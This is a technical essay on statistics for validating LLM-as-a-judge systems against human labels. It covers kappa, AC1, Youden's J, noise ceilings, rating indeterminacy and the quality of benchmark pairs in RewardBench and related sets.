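Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of outputs, and each passes half of them. They would both pass 25% and both reject 25% by chance, so expected agreement $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. If each passes 90% of the outputs instead, $p_e$ rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03/0.18, or 0.17, even though they still agree on 85%.

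*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) reports a drop of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 judged analyses written by 11 models, including itself, and one question was whether an analysis acknowledged a certain statistical problem. On a sample from older Claude models, the judge agreed with a researcher on 82 of 90 answers, with a kappa of 0.81. On a sample from newer models, it agreed on 95 of 105, almost the same rate, but kappa was only 0.53. The researchers attribute the lower kappa to skewed labels, since the newer models acknowledged the problem much more often.

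### When one label dominates

People disagree about whether a low kappa on skewed labels reflects a poor judge or a flaw in the statistic. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) argues that the flaw is in the statistic, because kappa can fall towards zero even when a judge is good at detecting the rare label.

High raw agreement can hide a poor judge when most labels are the same. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on faulty Python programs from high schools. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If nine in ten pieces of feedback are correct, a judge that accepts 96% of the correct ones and rejects 25% of the incorrect ones has a raw agreement of 89%.

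An invented example separates the two causes. Judge X handles 85% of good outputs and 85% of bad outputs correctly, on a balanced set and on a skewed one. Judge Y sees only the skewed set:

| | Judge X, balanced set | Judge X, skewed set | Judge Y, skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 85 of 100 | 153 of 180 | 165 of 180 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 85 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
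| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Judge X is equally good on both sets, so its kappa drops from 0.70 to 0.46 only because the mix of outputs changes. Judge Y's kappa is lower on the same skewed set because it misses 15 of the 20 bad outputs. A low kappa can therefore result from the mix of outputs or from the judge's errors, and a tester needs the full table of verdicts to determine which.

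The drop in Judge X's kappa still matters in practice. On the balanced set, 85% of the outputs it rejects are bad, but on the skewed set only 39% (17 of 44) are. If only 1% of outputs were bad, its kappa would be 0.08 and about 95% of its rejections would be false alarms. Someone who had to review every rejected output would find the judge much less useful, though its error rates hadn't changed.

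Kappa is misleading when the gold label never varies. The standard program for running judges on RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so the gold label is always "A". Kappa is then 0 even for a judge that is right 95% of the time, because chance agreement equals raw agreement. Norman and colleagues therefore predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench. When they shuffled the order of the answers, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

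Sometimes a sample is too small to show whether the judge or the statistic is at fault. Zhang and Coston also asked whether each explanation accurately described its code. The judge rated all 105 sampled explanations accurate, while the researcher found three inaccurate. They agreed on 97%, but kappa was 0. If the judge had caught one of the three, kappa would have been 0.49. Three failures are too few to measure how well a judge detects failures. Even a judge that catches two thirds of inaccurate explanations would miss all three in about one of every 27 such samples.

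### Weighted kappa, alpha and Gwet's coefficients

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, so on a scale from 1 to 5 it makes no difference whether the judge gives 4 or 1 to an answer that a person rated 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater labels $i$ and the other $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. The penalty is the distance between the two scores under linear weights and the square of that distance under quadratic weights. If one rater gives a 5, the penalty for a 1 from the other is four times the penalty for a 4 under linear weights and sixteen times under quadratic weights.

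Weighting can also change whether a judge passes. In Kumar's check, Qwen 3.8 Flash failed with an ordinary kappa of 0.681 but would have passed with its linear-weighted kappa of 0.715.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, copes with missing labels, and suits both categories and scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from pooling all the raters' labels and pairing them at random. With two raters and unordered categories, alpha is usually close to kappa and has the same problem with skewed labels.

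The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative for skewed labels. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

$K$ is the number of labels, and $\pi_k$ is the share of outputs given label $k$, averaged over the two raters. AC1's chance term shrinks as one label comes to dominate, while kappa's grows. For two raters who each pass 90% of outputs and agree on 85%, AC1 is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17. AC2 is a weighted version of AC1 for ratings on a scale.

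The lenient and strict judges introduced earlier show how much the choice matters. Of 80 good and 20 bad outputs, the lenient judge passes 76 good ones and rejects 10 bad ones, while the strict judge passes 68 and rejects 18. The last column is for a program that passes everything:

| Statistic | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
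| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |

The strict judge scores higher on kappa and alpha, while the lenient judge scores higher on AC1. More worryingly, the program that detects nothing has almost the same AC1 as the strict judge. The judge in Zhang and Coston's sample that missed all three inaccurate explanations would have an AC1 of 0.97. That value fairly reflects how often two raters give the same label, but it is a poor guide to whether a judge can find bad outputs.

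Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend AC2 for skewed ratings, along with rank correlation. They tested six judges of legal search results for Bloomberg, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC2, quadratic | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
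| Prometheus-2 8x7B | 40% | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 30% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Alpha and AC2 put the judges in almost the same order, so the choice between them hardly affects which judge a developer would pick here. Correlation changes the order more. Llama 2 70B gave the same score as people least often, but its Spearman correlation was the second highest. One likely reason is that it was consistently harsher or more lenient than people, a shift that rank and linear correlation both ignore. A consistently harsh judge could still choose the best of several answers, but it would fail too many answers against a fixed pass mark.

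### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that correcting for chance is beside the point when the tester knows the right labels. They recommend a statistic that combines sensitivity and specificity:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

This is Youden's J, which comes from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, but guessing scores 0.5. Judge X in the earlier example has a J of 0.70 on both sets, and Judge Y has a J of 0.17.

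The main argument for J concerns a common use of judges, which is to compare how often two models produce bad outputs. If the true share of bad outputs is $x$, the share that the judge rejects is

$$y = \text{specificity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{sensitivity})(1 - x)$$

Youden's J is the share of bad outputs that the judge catches minus the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If two models' true rates of bad outputs differ by $\Delta x$, their measured rates differ by $J \cdot \Delta x$. With a J of 0.5, a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 5.

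Collot and colleagues illustrate this with two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 outputs of which 83 were violations. The kappas in this table are calculated from their counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

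They rate Judge A higher, although Judge B has higher raw agreement and a higher kappa. But a larger measured gap is not always easier to detect, because false alarms also add random variation. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 outputs from each of two models whose true violation rates are 5% and 10%. Judge A would flag about 17.6% and 20.6% of the outputs, and Judge B about 10.0% and 12.4%. Judge A's gap is wider, but its margin of error is too. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors for both judges, so neither is better at telling the models apart. At true rates of 1% and 2%, Judge B would be slightly better despite its lower J.

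Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which a tester chose one of three judges and used it to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement. The researchers didn't test kappa or AC1. They drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range, so about half of the simulated judges did worse than guessing, whereas real candidates usually have much more similar error rates.

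J also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas a developer screening for dangerous content may accept many false alarms to catch one additional harmful output. J can also change on a new set of outputs, because the judge's error rates can change. For example, a judge that catches blatant violations may miss subtle ones, and its J will then fall if the new set contains more subtle violations.

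### The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues report a much larger gap between statistics. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for their 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. They call this "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

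The paper's explanation doesn't fit the formula for kappa. The paper describes the three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, puts chance agreement at about one third, and says that raw agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with chance agreement at 1/3, raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.775, which is only 7.5 points below the raw figure.

Ties are the most likely explanation. The researchers say they left out comparisons that people called a tie when they calculated raw agreement, but they don't say whether they did the same for kappa. If kappa includes ties and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%. GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench fell similarly, from 85% to 66%, when Zheng and colleagues counted ties. If so, leaving ties out of only one figure accounts for about 20 points of the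 gap, and the correction for chance accounts for about 17.

In the study's appendix, alpha is lower than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench, by 0.005 to 0.02, but the two are nearly identical for most judges on JudgeBench. Alpha falls below kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates, which could have happened on MT-Bench if people often called ties and judges rarely did.

None of this proves that kappa included ties, because the study doesn't report how many there were. A kappa of 0.48 would also fit 85% agreement if people and judges both chose the answer in one particular position more than 80% of the time, but the researchers describe the labels as balanced. They plan to release every verdict, which would let anyone recalculate both statistics on the same comparisons.

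The gap is smaller on the other two benchmarks, at about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues, who attribute the differences to the mix of labels, say they raise it. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the judge's error rate. For example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80, a gap of 10 points. The judges' average error rate was about 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, which accounts for most of both gaps.

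This rule also predicts the JudgeBench kappas to within 0.05 for 18 of the 21 judges. The largest exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.84. Human ties can't explain that difference because JudgeBench's gold labels include no ties.

The kappas on MT-Bench may still be correct as measures of agreement with ties counted, but a judge's rank then depends partly on how readily it calls a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement of all 21 judges on MT-Bench but ranked fourth on kappa. The gap of 33 to 41 points is not good evidence that this much of the judges' agreement was luck.

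### Verbal bands and small samples

Researchers often translate kappa into words. Han and colleagues use a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands are conventions. Judge X's error rates stay the same, but its agreement is "substantial" on the balanced set, "moderate" when 10% of outputs are bad and "slight" when 1% are. Studies also use different pass marks. Kumar used 0.7, and Zhang and Coston used 0.8.

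A small sample makes such cut-offs even less meaningful. A simple formula for the standard error of kappa with $n$ items is

$$SE = \frac{1}{1 - p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1 - p_o)}{n}}$$

In Kumar's check of 100 items, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a raw agreement of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.799, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.55. Dividing the standard error of the raw agreement (0.0286) by one minus the chance agreement (0.448) gives a standard error of 0.064 for kappa. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.67 to 0.92, so Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only judge that passed, could have a true kappa below 0.7.

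DeepSeek V4 Pro failed with a kappa of 0.592, but its interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.75, so its true kappa could be above the pass mark. The two judges' intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the judges are equally good. Because both judged the same items, comparing them directly on those items would be more precise.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. High agreement also narrows the interval. On 216 responses, Zhang and Coston found a kappa of 0.911 for an AI judge's classification of statistical methods, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.96.

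### Which statistic answers which question

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| How often does the judge give the gold label? | Raw agreement, with the score of a program that always gives the commonest label |
| Do two fallible raters agree more than their use of labels would produce by chance? | Kappa, or alpha for several raters or missing labels |
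| Are disagreements on a scale large or small? | Weighted kappa, or alpha with weights |
| Does the judge put outputs in the right order? | Rank correlation |
| Can the judge tell good outputs from bad, whatever the mix? | Balanced accuracy or Youden's J |
| Which kind of error does the judge make? | Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately |

AC1 is closest to raw agreement. It may suit a tester who wants to know whether two raters are interchangeable on a typical set of outputs, but not one who needs to detect rare failures.

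When a judge compares two answers, a tester can easily avoid skewed labels by shuffling the answers so that each label is correct half the time. Raw agreement then works well, as Collot and colleagues point out. When the judge grades single outputs, a researcher can publish the full table of verdicts and gold labels. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer and estimate how the judge would do on a different mix of labels if its error rates stayed the same.

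The remaining dispute is over which single number best predicts a judge's usefulness when bad outputs are rare. To settle it, researchers could score real judges by kappa, AC1 and J on the same gold labels, then use each judge for an actual task, such as ranking models by their rate of violations. They would need to repeat this at several rates of bad outputs, and for tasks in which false alarms and misses are not equally harmful. They would also need enough bad outputs. If a judge truly rejects 85% of bad outputs, estimating that figure to within ten points takes about 50 of them, which means labelling about 500 randomly drawn outputs when 10% are bad.

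## Whether human labels can serve as the standard

Raw agreement, kappa and Youden's J all compare a judge with gold labels. When the labels come from people, some labels are wrong, and a judge is marked wrong for giving the right verdict on those items. A low score can therefore come from a poor judge or from poor labels. How often people disagree with one another gives a first indication of how good the labels are.

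### The noise ceiling

Suppose that one answer in every comparison really is better, and that each annotator picks the worse one at a rate $e$, independently of everyone else. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons. That makes the error rate $e$ about 0.106, so each person picks the worse answer roughly one time in nine. A perfect judge would match an annotator only when the annotator was right, so its score against these labels, called the noise ceiling, would be about 89%.

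The same reasoning turns a judge's score $S$ into an estimate of its true accuracy $a$:

$$S = a(1-e) + (1-a)e \quad\text{and therefore}\quad a = \frac{S - e}{1 - 2e}$$

GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, which implies a true accuracy of (0.85 − 0.106)/0.787, or about 94%. The same 85% would imply a true accuracy of 97% if two people had agreed on 78% of comparisons, and 92% if they had agreed on 84%.

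### When people make the same mistakes

By this calculation, GPT-4 is more accurate than the people whose votes it was compared with, because a judge as accurate as one annotator would score only 81%. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and people are often misled by the same things.

In an invented set of 100 comparisons, the worse answer is longer and more confident in 20. Each person picks the worse answer 70% of the time in those 20, and 5% of the time in the other 80. One judge always sides with the majority of people, and another is always right:

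| | True accuracy | Agreement with one person | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 82% | 84% | 91% |
| Judge that follows the majority | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 82% | 89% |

The judge that copies people's mistakes agrees with them more often than they agree with each other, even though it is slightly less accurate than they are. The perfect judge agrees with people less often than either the copying judge or other people do. Tests that compare a judge with each annotator in turn, such as the alternative annotator test, have the same weakness because they still use the other annotators' labels as the standard.

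The formula also fails when some comparisons are toss-ups. If everyone agreed on 62 of 100 comparisons and flipped a coin on the other 38, two people would again agree on 81, but no judge could expect to score more than 81%. GPT-4's 85% suggests that on at least some of the comparisons that divide MT-Bench voters, most voters prefer one answer and GPT-4 tends to pick it. We can't tell from the votes whether GPT-4 picks that answer because the answer is better or because people and GPT-4 favor the same style.

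### Slips, missing knowledge and open questions

The noise ceiling assumes that annotators' errors are slips, such as those made by skimming an answer or clicking the wrong button. A majority vote removes most slips. If each annotator is wrong 10.6% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 3% of the time, and the majority of five about 1%.

Another method is adjudication, in which an extra person settles the items on which two annotators disagree. If the adjudicator is as error-prone as the annotators, the error rate is the same 3%, but each item needs an average of 2.19 labels instead of three. An adjudicator who has more time or can see the annotators' reasons may do better. Items on which both annotators make the same mistake never reach the adjudicator.

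Majority voting can make labels less accurate when annotators lack the knowledge to judge an answer. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of being fooled by a confident wrong answer, a majority of three will be fooled 78% of the time. Adjudication helps only if the adjudicator knows more than the annotators. Expert labels can help, but experts are expensive and also make mistakes. They are also the wrong people to ask if a developer wants to know what ordinary users will like.

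Some questions have more than one defensible answer, so neither voting nor expertise can produce a single correct label. A majority vote selects the more common answer, and an adjudicator selects their own. Experts may agree on one answer only because they had the same training.

When annotators struggle to answer a question, a tester can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a different one. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected ratings of chatbot replies for the UPHELD benchmark. In a pilot study, they asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable, but people struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. The researchers instead asked whether a single reply was reasonable.

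Subasic and colleagues also mixed in replies whose quality they already knew. Random replies got the lowest marks, and reworded versions of the human writer's reply got the highest, so the annotators were paying some attention. Checks like these catch careless annotators, but they are too easy to show whether someone can judge a difficult item.

Five people rated each reply in UPHELD, so a tester can score a judge separately on the replies where all five agreed and on those where they split. The judge's apparent errors on the unanimous replies are less likely to be due to noisy labels, though five people can still make the same mistake.

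### How many people an AI judge is worth

Researchers can measure a judge against a more dependable human standard by using items that many people have labelled. Tang and Qu (2026) did this for grammar in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where the benchmark's creators had marked one sentence as acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 of these pairs, at most half of the people chose the marked sentence.

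The researchers wanted to know whether AI judges could find such doubtful labels. They tested three models, either by having them choose the better sentence or by having them rate each sentence separately from 1 to 5. They also formed panels of one, three and five people, and compared both the models and the panels with the people who were not on the panels:

| | Agreement with the majority | Share of doubtful labels found | F1 |
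|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90% | 39% | 0.25 |
| Three models, choosing by majority vote | 95% | 11% | 0.16 |

F1 combines the share of doubtful labels found with the share of flagged labels that are doubtful. By this measure, no AI judge was worth more than one person. Yet when Gemini chose between the sentences, it agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five did. A program that accepted every label would also agree with the majority on roughly 94% of pairs, because most labels are sound. The vote among three models didn't help because it could flag only labels that at least two of them rejected.

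Tang and Qu had predicted that the best AI judge would do worse than three people. Its F1 was 0.08 lower, but with only 19 doubtful labels, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.30 lower to 0.15 higher. They also tested 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the best AI judge again matched one person but not three.

The sentences in one of the French pairs differ only in whether the verb after "the majority of Pierre's friends" is singular or plural. The 12 people who judged the pair split evenly. Both forms are common in French, so more votes might never produce a clear winner. The researchers point out that a doubtful label may reflect differences in dialect or degrees of acceptability rather than an error in the benchmark.

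The study also found signs that AI judges share errors with the models they help test. The researchers ran ten smaller language models on the sentence pairs and looked only at pairs whose label most people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on pairs that the main AI judge had flagged than on pairs it had accepted. They also scored lower on pairs that a single person had flagged, but that gap was smaller than the gap for any AI judge the researchers had planned to test. Removing the pairs that the main AI judge flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random did.

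A developer can't avoid the errors in human labels just by having AI judges write or correct the labels. A judge tested against those labels might be marked correct when it makes the same mistakes as the models that wrote or corrected them.

### Forced choices and response sets

A person can also find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. For example, the comment "You people never learn" might be toxic if it refers to an ethnic group, but not if it refers to fans of a football team. A rater who doesn't know which group is meant could reasonably choose either label.

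Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick one label. The alternative is to ask the rater for every label that could reasonably apply. These labels form the rater's response set, which in a toxicity task is "toxic", "not toxic" or both.

An invented example shows what forced choice loses. Two groups rate the same comment, and people who accept both labels pick each one half the time when they have to choose:

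| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced to choose, pick "toxic" | Accept "toxic" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Consider a forum that removes any comment that at least half of raters could see as toxic. It would keep this comment based on Group 1's answers and remove it based on Group 2's, even though the two groups' forced choices are identical.

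Guerdan and colleagues describe the relationship for each item as

$$O = F\theta$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters with each response set, $O$ lists the share who pick each label under forced choice, and $F$ gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given label. They prove that $O$ determines $\theta$ only if the task is fully specified, which means that every possible response set has its own option. The toxic comment task would be fully specified if it added a "maybe" option and told raters to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable. Without such an option, infinitely many values of $\theta$ fit the same forced choices.

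This matters for testing judges because people and judges can have different versions of $F$. If both treat a comment as borderline, but people usually choose "not toxic" and the judge usually chooses "toxic", their agreement will be low. A judge can also match people's forced choices while differing considerably from them on which labels are acceptable.

For each label, the researchers' preferred measure compares the share of people who accept the label with the share of runs in which the judge accepts it. In Group 2, 70% of people accept "toxic" and 90% accept "not toxic". If the judge's shares are 50% and 80%, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.05. The measure averages this error over all items, and lower scores are better.

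Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance, factual consistency and fluency, to test how much the choice of agreement measure matters. They ran each model ten times per item with each kind of instruction and picked the best judge according to each of several measures. They then checked how well each chosen judge filtered out the same outputs as people would, and how well it estimated the number of outputs with a certain property, such as being toxic.

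In the published study of nine commercial models, judges chosen by standard agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement for the toxicity task and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Yet Mistral Small's filtering decisions matched people's decisions best, and Claude's were 30% less consistent with people's decisions.

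These are extreme cases. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the judge that did best on the standard measure was also the best for estimation. On fluency, choosing the wrong judge increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

The main weakness is that the researchers had no response sets from people. They started from people's forced choices and assumed how many of those who picked the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried the range of values they had measured in the models. On fluency, for example, the figure was 10% for one model and 53% for another. When the assumed figure for people was low, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. Response sets did clearly better only when it reached about 20% to 30%. The study doesn't show which figure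 is realistic for people.

The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers used them to define good performance at both jobs. That is reasonable if the judge's user wants to decide how to treat borderline cases. The 31% figure depends on the experiments, but the proof that forced choices lose information is independent of them.

The most practical suggestion for testers is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If forced-choice labels already exist, a tester can collect both kinds of answer on a small sample and use them to estimate $F$. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of answer worked nearly as well as complete response sets.

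### Twelve judges against one voter

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors write their own questions, so a typical comparison has only one vote. Suppose twelve AI judges all prefer the same answer in each of many such comparisons, but the voters chose that answer only 60% of the time. This may not mean the voters were careless, even though twelve judges seem unlikely to all be wrong.

If errors are independent, each row of this table explains the 60% equally well:

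| Voters' error rate | Unanimous verdicts that are right | Voters who match the judges | Agreement between two voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.5% | 60% | 82% |
| 30% | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 52% |

One vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which row is correct. A second vote on the same comparisons would make it much easier to tell, because two voters would agree 82% of the time if the first row is correct but only 52% of the time if the last one is.

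Twelve matching verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem if the judges have the same biases. A shared preference, perhaps for thorough answers, could make the judges unanimous. Arena reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, but that bias probably wouldn't make them unanimous, because it would lead judges from different developers to favour different answers.

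There is some evidence that voters and judges differ systematically. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes and says that it predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier judges such as GPT-5. This is the company's claim about its own model. If it is accurate, the advantage must come from patterns in the votes that the other judges miss, because random slips in new votes are unpredictable. Those patterns might reflect voters' good taste or their weakness for flattery.

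Researchers sometimes use an AI judge to decide whether a voter made a mistake. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In each case, a top model had lost to a much weaker one and an AI judge called the vote atypical, so it is plausible that the voters made mistakes. But using AI judges to screen votes would be circular as a general method, because testers who discard the votes that AI judges call atypical will then find that AI judges agree well with the remaining voters.

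### Is disagreement noise or information?

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators as noise and each human label as an imperfect measurement of the right answer. They reduce the noise with more votes, better instructions or more skilled annotators, then give each item one gold label. Others, who often call their approach perspectivism, say this discards real differences between people. They prefer to keep the whole distribution of labels, so a comment that 60% of people call toxic is labeled 60% toxic and 40% not toxic.

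A tester can score a judge against such a distributional label by running the judge several times and comparing the shares. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of the judge's runs that produced it. The result is 0 when the shares are identical, and it becomes very large when the judge almost never gives a label that many people chose. Of the forced-choice measures that Guerdan and colleagues tested, this one often picked the best judges, but it can't recover information that forced choice has lost.

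Distributional labels also require many annotators. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 12 out of 20, the range is still 36% to 81%. The distribution includes mistakes too, so a split of 90% to 10% might mean that one person in ten disagrees, or that one in ten wasn't paying attention.

The right approach depends on the question. When people disagree about the sum in the bookstore example, the right answer doesn't change, but for the blog posts about Hawaii, a judge that predicts how the votes split is more useful than one that only predicts the winner. Many real items, such as an explanation that is clear but slightly inaccurate, involve both fact and taste.

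A tester who wants to separate voters' noise from a judge's errors needs more than one label per item, and each kind of extra label answers a different question:

| What to collect | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A second verdict from the same person some weeks later | How often people contradict themselves |
| Verdicts from ten or more new people | Whether the first voter or the judge is closer to the majority |
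| Verdicts from experts who have time to check and don't know the earlier verdicts | Whether the majority is correct |
| Response sets | Whether people would accept more than one label |

Paying experts to check only the items where the judge and the voter disagree would miss the errors they share, because those are among the items where they agree. If errors on MT-Bench were independent at the rates calculated from Zheng and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 and a voter would both be wrong on about 0.6% of comparisons. Experts who checked 200 comparisons on which the two agreed should then find one or two errors. If they found ten, voters and GPT-4 would probably be making the same mistakes, and the 94% estimate of GPT-4's true accuracy would be too high.

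## Whether hard test pairs measure the ability to judge

A test set of easy pairs can't separate good judges. Suppose a set has 1,000 pairs, and every judge gets the 900 easy ones right. On the other 100, one judge is right 60% of the time and another 80%. Their overall scores are 96% and 98%, so a few wrong labels could hide the difference. Dropping the easy pairs would widen the gap from 2 points to 20. But the test's builder then needs hard pairs with correct labels, and most ways of making pairs harder to judge also make them harder to label.

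### Polished answers with something wrong

LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers, many of which include a plain answer to the given instruction and a polished answer to a different one. Suppose the instruction is to write one quiz question about the French Revolution. The better answer is "In which year did a crowd storm the Bastille?", but a judge that rewards detail will pick an elegant three-paragraph history instead.

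*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that the builders made some of these pairs by using an answer to a closely related instruction as the worse answer, then keeping the pairs that fooled ChatGPT. This method fails when the two instructions are so similar that an answer to one also answers the other. In one pair, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The answer labelled better advises a smooth surface and a "compatible" material. The other answer, apparently written for a question about warped prints, recommends glue, a hotter printing bed and several other fixes that also stop prints from coming loose.

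RewardBench (2024) reuses LLMBar pairs and adds pairs from other sources, with a different labelling rule for each source. Some of its harder chat pairs come from MT-Bench, and in these the answer labelled as better is the one GPT-4 scored higher. In one pair, about business etiquette in Japan, that answer is a 13-item list that says women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, which is the reverse of the usual custom. The other answer is shorter and accurate, so a judge that notices the false claim and chooses the accurate answer is marked wrong.

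RewardBench is close to saturated, since the top kappa of 0.90 that Norman and colleagues found corresponds to about 95% raw agreement.

RM-Bench separates content from style more systematically. For its chat pairs, GPT-4o wrote a good answer, and a model inserted factual errors into a copy. Both versions come in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain text, and a detailed text with formatting. In easy pairs the good answer has the richer style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the flawed answer has the richer style. If a judge's score falls sharply from easy to hard pairs, style is probably influencing its verdicts.

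In one normal pair, the user wants a recipe for Opor Ayam, an Indonesian chicken curry, and the planted error is calling the dish a soup. The answer with this error is complete and uses more authentic spices, while the other breaks off halfway. In hard pairs, the good answer may also be too short to be useful. When a user asks how to make escargot, the answer labelled better summarizes the recipe in one sentence, while the other gives ingredients, measurements, oven temperature and baking time. A cook would reasonably choose the detailed answer, even if it contains a small error.

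### Four answers, or a whole conversation

*RewardBench 2* makes the task harder partly by changing the format. In five of its six domains, each question comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If a judge has an independent 90% chance of preferring the good answer to each bad one, it will pick the good answer out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³). *RewardBench 2* reports that models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, but some of that drop comes from the extra answers rather than from harder comparisons.

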